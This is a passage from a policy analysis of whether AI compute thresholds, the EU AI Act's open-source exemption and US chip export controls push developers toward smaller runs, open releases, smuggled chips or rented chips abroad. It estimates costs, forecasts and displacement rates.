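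With fixed methods, each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before. An accelerating fall in loss therefore suggests that OpenAI's methods improved, its runs grew much faster, or both, but loss alone can't show which. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. If much of it came from larger runs, the figures are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve below a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports a concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

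Anthropic's progress provides better evidence of efficiency. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. Readers cannot verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

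### How many models cross the thresholds

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It believed that another 22 models fell below this threshold but could not rule out that some had crossed it. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross each threshold by the end of each year. The ranges in the table are their 90% intervals.

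| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, end of 2024 | 24 | None known |
| Counted, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Counted, mid-2025 | 33 | Grok-3, possibly others |
| Forecast, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Forecast, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |

Epoch AI's own forecast was similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 10 to 80 in its alternative scenarios.

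Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, before the EU's threshold applied to anyone, so it can serve as a rough estimate of what would have happened without the law. Their median forecast was 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. A steady rise between the two would have reached 34 in the middle of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's count of 33.

The match is weak evidence that the law had no effect. The EU's duties for the largest models began only in August 2025. Developers had known of the threshold since the end of 2023 but had less reason to act on it before the duties began. The forecast is also too imprecise to reveal a moderate effect. If the law kept 20 of the 77 expected models below 10^25 by the end of 2026, the remaining 57 would still fall within the forecast's range. Kumar and Manning mention that rules might discourage companies from releasing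 models above a threshold, but do not estimate by how much. Epoch AI's forecast does not account for regulation.

A low count could also mean that developers were publishing less. Epoch AI notes that leading companies have become less willing to share details of their training. The count also depends on how a separate model is defined. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model in its forecast because R1 is V3 with further training, but a regulator might count two. Erben and colleagues add that OpenAI updates its models so often that it is increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

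### What a developer saves by stopping short

How many developers we should expect to stay below a threshold depends on how much compliance costs compared with the run itself. Denain and Wu convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate is based on Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, pretraining that achieves 15–35% of that peak, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, with a middle estimate of about $250 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it uses the chips less efficiently.

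Compliance costs will vary with the law and with how much testing a developer already does. Suppose they come to $10 million for one model, enough to pay 25 specialists $300,000 each and spend $2.5 million on outside testing. That is 4% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 and 40% of the cost of a run at 10^25. It is 0.2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and 7% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year.

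We can estimate which developers would stay below a threshold by also assuming that each doubling of compute adds the same value to a model, and that developers add compute until the extra value no longer covers the extra cost. A developer who had planned a run slightly above the threshold would then lose very little by shrinking it, and would save the $10 million cost of complying. Developers who had planned runs of up to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would stop just below the 10^26 threshold, and those who had planned runs of up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would stop just below the 10^25 threshold. Developers with larger plans would go ahead and comply.

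A company that already complies because of another model has less reason to shrink a training run. If the added cost is $1 million instead of $10 million, only developers who had planned less than about 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP would stop at the 10^26 threshold. Developers planning larger runs would also stop there if they feared publicity, lawsuits or delay enough. Delay should matter less in the EU than under a licensing system, because a developer has to notify the Commission but does not have to wait for its approval.

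The incentive to keep training runs small is probably weak for the richest companies and stronger for a smaller developer near the EU's threshold. A start-up planning a $30 million run might reasonably cut it to $24 million to stay below the threshold.

### Looking for runs that stop short

If developers are shrinking training runs to stay below the EU threshold, a bunching test should show more models than expected just below 10^25 FLOP and fewer than expected between 10^25 and about 2 × 10^25. To check whether the law was responsible, a researcher could repeat the test on models from before December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, and at a level where no law sets a threshold, such as 5 × 10^25. Neither Epoch AI nor Kumar and Manning ran such a test on their data.

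It would be difficult to tell from Epoch AI's data whether developers keep training runs below a threshold. Many developers do not publish their compute, so Epoch AI estimates some of it from models' scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

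Such errors can easily hide bunching. Suppose that without a law, ten models would fall in each of the bands below, and in the bands on either side. The law leads four developers who had planned runs just above 10^25 to stop just below it. A researcher then estimates every model's compute. A third of the estimates are correct, a third are half the true value, and a third are double it.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Without the law | With the law | As the researcher estimates it |
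|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 × 10^24 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 5–10 × 10^24 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 1–2 × 10^25 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The law has stopped 40% of the developers in the third band, but the estimates show ten models on each side of the threshold. A researcher would see only a gentle decline from the smallest band to the largest, which could have many causes.

The real data are even sparser, with only nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list having estimates between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, so restricting the test to those would remove most of the data. It would also skew the sample towards developers who publish their figures, and developers who deliberately stay below a threshold may prefer not to publish theirs.

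Single examples are weak evidence that developers shrink training runs to avoid a threshold. Meta's video generator Movie Gen took slightly less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but in the same year Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly four times that amount, so the company was hardly determined to stay under it.

Regulators could run a better test than outsiders. The European Commission can ask developers how much compute they used to train their smaller general-purpose models, as well as those above 10^25 FLOP. The reported figures could still be off by up to 30%, but that is much less than the factor of 2.2 for outside estimates. Developers could also misreport deliberately.

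### Business reasons for a smaller run

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a disclosure by Kaplan reported by IT之家. California's 10^26 threshold had applied since January, so Anthropic may have been avoiding it, but the smaller runs need not be a response to the law.

Anthropic's models are not convincing evidence that compute thresholds push developers toward smaller training runs. A developer avoiding California's threshold should stop just below it, because cutting compute further would make the model less capable without reducing the paperwork. Anthropic would also gain little by keeping most, but not all, of its models below the threshold, since California requires a safety framework from a large company once it has trained a single model above it. Any Claude model trained with more than 10^25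 operations would also still cross the EU's threshold.

The cost of running a model gives developers a stronger reason to keep it small. Smaller models answer faster and need less hardware, which is why companies distil them from larger ones. Saving a tenth of a cent on each of 10 billion monthly answers saves a company $10 million a month, as much as the whole compliance cost in the earlier example.

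For several years, pretraining also seemed to offer a poor return. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The main exception, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o1 but also scored lower on capability, which gave OpenAI a good commercial reason to spend additional money on reinforcement learning.

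Technical problems may also have kept training runs small. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the sudden improvement in early 2026 came when the company fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

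If gw is right, OpenAI expanded its pretraining after the EU's duties and California's law had both taken effect. That counts against the idea that thresholds hold back the leading developers. It is weaker evidence about smaller ones, because OpenAI had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with GPT-4 and had no prospect of building a competitive model below it.

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of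 computing operations.

A company that follows others may be able to skip many of those experiments by learning from rivals which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can skip most of the experiments, they can reproduce a frontier model with much less compute than the leader used, and their compute counts will not include the leader's.

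The large research budget also lets a developer move compute where outsiders cannot see it. Suppose OpenAI had cut its final runs in 2024 by a fifth to stay below some threshold and spent the roughly $100 million it saved on experiments. Its total spending would not have changed, so the displacement rate, measured in dollars, would have been 1. Public lists of models would have shown only the smaller runs. The company would have released a somewhat weaker model, but if the experiments produced better methods, its next model could have made up the loss without using more compute in the final run.

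## Whether AI rules push developers toward open releases

Developers choose how to release a model as well as how large to make it. They can keep the weights private and sell access through their own servers, which lets them cut off customers who misuse the model, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change. If open models face fewer legal requirements, some developers might publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. Others could then build on those weights, mostly without legal duties of their own, because the EU treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes a lot of compute.

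Developers were publishing weights before any of these laws existed, so a large number of open models is not evidence of displacement.

### How the law treats open weights

The EU's AI Act gives open models a narrow advantage. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about their models to companies that build on them. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers are exempt from these duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission notes that providers of models with systemic risk face additional duties even if the models are open-source.

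| Duty in the EU | Closed, no systemic risk | Open-source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents | No | No | Yes |

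The exemption therefore mainly helps models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Above 10^25, publishing the weights normally saves a developer none of these duties.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must also not monetise the model and must make its parameters, architecture and usage information public, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get an additional licence. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Llama 3.1 405B also took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the exemption cannot explain why Meta published it.

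For a few months, US export rules distinguished more sharply between open and closed models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that officials would refuse licences by default. The control did not cover weights that were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A company might therefore have needed a licence to install its closed model in a foreign data centre, but not to publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

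The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect. The framework shows how a law can reward openness, but it had almost no time to change anyone's behaviour, and few models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then.

California's law, whose wording New York and Illinois largely share, makes no exception for open weights. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify, which includes publishing the weights. Publishing the weights may still reduce how much a developer has to report in practice, because it may never learn of misuse that it might have noticed if it ran the model on its own servers.

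### What the exemption is worth

Suppose the documentation and the representative cost a developer $500,000 a year. A company that earns $50 million a year by selling access to its model would lose the same amount if free copies took 1% of its sales. The loss could easily be larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that, between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models.

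The exemption is more likely to sway a developer that earns little from selling access to its models, such as a university laboratory or a company that makes its money elsewhere. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports several examples of such companies from an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. IBM uses its open models to sell consulting and software, and Nvidia uses its own to sell chips. Alibaba and Google use the strength of their models to attract customers to their cloud services. All of these companies would have the same reasons to release open models without the AI Act.

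### Why developers open and close their models

The largest and most capable open models are nearly all Chinese. @IT reports that China treats open weights as a way to lead in AI by 2030, and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with measures including an $8 billion state fund. Low prices also attract foreign customers. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

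US chip controls may give Chinese laboratories another reason to release open weights, because a company short of chips can let customers run its model on their own chips. That would be displacement, but the chip controls would be causing it rather than the lighter treatment of open weights.

Several developers have recently become less open, even though the EU's exemption has applied since August 2025. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out in November 2026 only as a paid service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

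Alibaba's choices look commercial, since a company has most to lose by giving away its best model, but they also fit the law's incentives. The small version, with 27 billion parameters, would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it probably falls below the threshold, where an open licence qualifies it for the exemption. The large version may have passed the threshold, in which case Alibaba would lose no exemption in Europe by restricting the licence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether licences become stricter at 10^25 FLOP or at whatever size customers will pay for.

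OpenAI released its open models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for AI developers began. The timing is weak evidence that the law prompted the release. OpenAI had announced the plan in March, about two months after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention to Chinese open models. It would also have had to comply with the EU's rules for its larger closed models whether or not it released open ones.

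Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, fits the same explanation. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* links the release to competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to business customers who want control over their data and costs. Amazon also sells access to Ergo on its own cloud, where the model runs on Amazon's chips.

Ergo may nevertheless benefit from the exemption. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion of them for each token, and the formula for training compute counts only those. Amazon would have had to train it on about 30 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would have needed about 300 trillion to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning would add to the training compute. Ergo could therefore be on either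 side of the EU's threshold, and its size probably puts it below California's, whatever its licence.

The French company Mistral has changed its release policy more often than the EU has changed the law. It released its first model openly in September 2023, before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, but kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, after the agreement. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

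The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has also grown, and RedMonk finds that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. The evidence as a whole suggests that competition and revenue drive most decisions about openness. It does not rule out that the rules affect smaller developers, who attract less attention and for whom the paperwork costs relatively more.

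Governments may also be giving developers a reason to avoid open releases. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might bar US companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then shared a letter against restricting open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it.

### False labels and withheld models

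A developer could claim the exemption without being very open. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 models in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) and found that many marketed as open source were open-weight at best, with developers withholding information about training data. Mozilla's 2026 report on open AI, which Tom's Hardware summarises, counted 16 notable open releases. None came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

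This is good evidence that developers use the "open source" label loosely, but weak evidence that they do so to avoid the rules. The EU's exemption does not require a model to be described as open source, so a developer can qualify without meeting the stricter definition. Companies also had a marketing reason to use the label. Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, five months before EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

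In at least one case, European rules led a company to release less. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 vision models and for Llama 4 then denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. The case shows that a developer can respond to rules by withholding open weights from one region while publishing them elsewhere. It does not test the AI Act's exemption, because Meta's complaint mostly concerned data protection law, in particular whether it could train on Europeans' posts.

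### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models affect what the law can achieve even if the law never causes an open release. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so it has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2024.

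Open models seem to trail closed ones by longer in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

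| Ability | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General tests, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average of the best open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Cybersecurity | 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
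| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 within a month because no better open model appeared. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, with 60% of it using private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. Developers may have tuned open models to public tests, but the new index also includes more scientific work, where open models do badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Kimi scored higher than every other model on a test of work in a computer terminal.

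These lags apply only to users who can run the best open model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips to run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip, 23 points below. Most people would therefore have to pay a hosting company, which could watch for misuse, or wait longer for a small model. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

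### Why the lag limits a rule on closed models

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model with some dangerous ability on 1 January, and an open model with the same ability will appear on 1 July. A rule that blocks the closed model for three months delays public access by three months. A rule that blocks it for a year delays access by only six, because after 1 July people can download the ability instead:

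delay in access = the shorter of the restriction and the lag

In cybersecurity, open models lag closed ones by six to seven months, so a rule that covers only closed models can keep an ability from the public for about half a year at most. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applies similar reasoning to Mythos, an Anthropic model that has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to approved organisations.

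"Moot" is too strong if organisations use the six months well. That is long enough to repair many security flaws, provided that defenders can use the closed model and attackers cannot. The open models Uren has in mind were also less capable than the strongest closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

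The limit also assumes that open developers work independently. If they catch up partly by distilling closed models, blocking a closed model leaves them with one fewer to distill. The open model in the example might then arrive in October instead of July, and the rule would delay access by nine months. Developers can also have private models that are more advanced than their released ones, so the lag behind the best closed models, including unreleased ones, may be longer than the measured lag.

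Users can switch to open models even when no developer switches to open releases. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the security company Hacktron tests open models partly because it fears that a closed one might come under export controls or stop helping with security work without warning. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has already switched for a similar reason. When attackers broke into its systems, closed models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used one of Z.ai's GLM models for its defence. Companies had chosen those safeguards themselves, but a law requiring such safeguards would push users the same way.

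### Scrutiny and the problem of recall

The EU regulates open models more lightly partly on the idea that outsiders can do some of the checking a regulator would otherwise do. They can examine a published model's weights and repeat each other's tests without worrying that the provider has changed the model in between. Defenders can also adapt the model to their own systems and keep their data private. But outsiders can't learn much about the training data from the weights, which may be why the EU still requires open-source providers to publish a summary of it.

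The main argument against open releases is that nobody can recall published weights. By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, according to Technically's *What's going on with open-weight models*, and many had used them to build new models. Suppose testers discover a serious danger one month after a release, and the world needs two years to protect itself. The provider of a closed model could end access that day, but an open model would leave the world exposed for the full two years.

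Users of open models can also easily remove or bypass safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face defend itself would also help an attacker. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that open models' shrinking lag behind frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

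Testing a model before publication reduces the conflict between allowing scrutiny and being able to recall the model. The EU requires such testing for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, open or closed, but an open model as large as Ergo might fall below that threshold. If the Commission designates such a model as posing systemic risk only after the weights are public, the provider can no longer control who uses them.

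## Whether limits push training to unmonitored providers and other countries

Developers can also respond to a restriction by training elsewhere. Compute thresholds are too new to show how often this happens, and they give developers little reason to move, since anyone who complies may train a model of any size. US export controls on AI chips are a closer test because they restrict computing power itself. Chinese companies have had four years and a great deal of money to find ways around these controls.

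The export controls probably cause more displacement than a threshold would. A Chinese company cannot gain permission to buy a banned chip by filing a report. The Chinese government does not enforce the US rules, and reselling a smuggled chip inside China is legal.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule did not cover them.

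BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits in October 2023 so that they covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but unusually fast memory. A model that is answering questions spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so the H20 suits that work far better than its arithmetic speed suggests. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this work. As with the 10,000-ton cruisers, the designers put as much as they could into features the limit did not restrict.

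The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of legal purchases and, for the H200, an estimate by the researcher Erich Grunewald. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one H100.

| Nvidia chip | Legal to buy in China | What Nvidia reduced | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | Nothing | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Connection speed | 121,000 | 38,000 |
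| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Connection speed | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | Arithmetic speed | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| H200 | Since the start of 2026, with a licence | Nothing | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The rules have loosened and tightened several times since. The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by having officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker sells for use in the United States.

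The Institute for Progress (2026), a US think tank, estimated that the new policy could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) puts deliveries by November at only about 40,000. Lifting this limit therefore brought back little of the trade. One reason is that the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). Another may be that Chinese companies had found ways to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars Nvidia from selling to them.

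### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the total.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up to about 530,000 on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

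The first method's estimate depends heavily on the largest cases. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, accounts for about 40% of the alleged total, because Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of its chips in an audit. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. However, Grunewald cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips through other companies.

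Other estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's second method also draws on the think tank's estimate.

Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons.

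More recent evidence points toward the upper part of the range. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 and its cooling draw roughly one kilowatt, so this is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the claim and has published only part of it. The figure also covers most of 2026, when smuggling may have grown.

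### Rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. So companies with no Chinese parent bought Nvidia's chips, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them out. Three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

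In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of its 2.8 million total for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model in November and lowered the share to about a fifth. But it estimated that rented chips provide a third of the computing power that Chinese laboratories can use to train their most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total.

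The April article cast doubt on the usefulness of rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign site. This objection is weak, because a run inside one data centre in Johor sends most of its traffic between chips in the same building, and the laboratory in China only has to supervise it. The November article describes rented clusters as among the most useful that Chinese laboratories have, since they are much larger than clusters of Chinese-made chips.

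Chinese laboratories also seem to use restricted chips for their best models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers were trained on Blackwell chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* names the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. They could have obtained the chips only by renting or smuggling them.

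### How much of the lost computing power came back

To estimate a displacement rate, we need to know how much computing power Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The best available guide is the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2026. If Nvidia could sell the H200 to China without restriction, the institute calculated, the United States would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much newly made computing power as China. China's share of the two countries' combined gain would be 13% to 45%.

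A second guide is how much computing power Chinese companies obtained despite the controls, since they would presumably have had at least as much without them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points and rented chips about 5, for a total of roughly 14%.

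Without the controls, they might have bought 15%, 20% or 30% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. They legally bought about 0.46 million from foreign companies, so the controls would have reduced their legal purchases by about 2.5, 3.5 or 5.5 million, respectively.

It is also unclear how much of the activity elsewhere the controls caused. They caused nearly all of the smuggling, but ByteDance would probably have rented some foreign data centres anyway to serve TikTok's users outside China. China has made chips equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. It would have made some of them without the controls, though probably fewer, because its companies prefer Nvidia's chips. The table shows the displacement rate under different assumptions.

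| What the controls caused | China would have bought 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smuggling (0.66 million) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| All smuggling and half the renting (1.17 million) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| All smuggling and renting, and half of home production (2.14 million) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

A reasonable middle estimate is that Chinese companies recovered about a third (0.33) of the lost computing power, but the share could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could move the middle estimate down to 0.23 or up to 0.60. Only the assumptions in the bottom left of the table produce a result close to the full recovery that the hydraulic view predicts.

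Most of these figures describe the end of 2025, and the rate may also have risen since then. Renting has expanded quickly, and the tracked sites in Johor and neighbouring Batam, Indonesia, added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. But demand would have grown without the controls too, so growth in renting does not by itself show that companies are recovering a larger share.

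Smuggled or rented chips are worth somewhat less to their users than chips bought legally. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a company gets only half to two-thirds as much computing power for its money, and Nvidia will not repair them. A rented chip works as well in Johor as it would in Shanghai, but the customer can suddenly lose access to it. In early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

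### Scarcity and DeepSeek-V3

Restricting chips could also backfire by making Chinese developers more efficient. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months.

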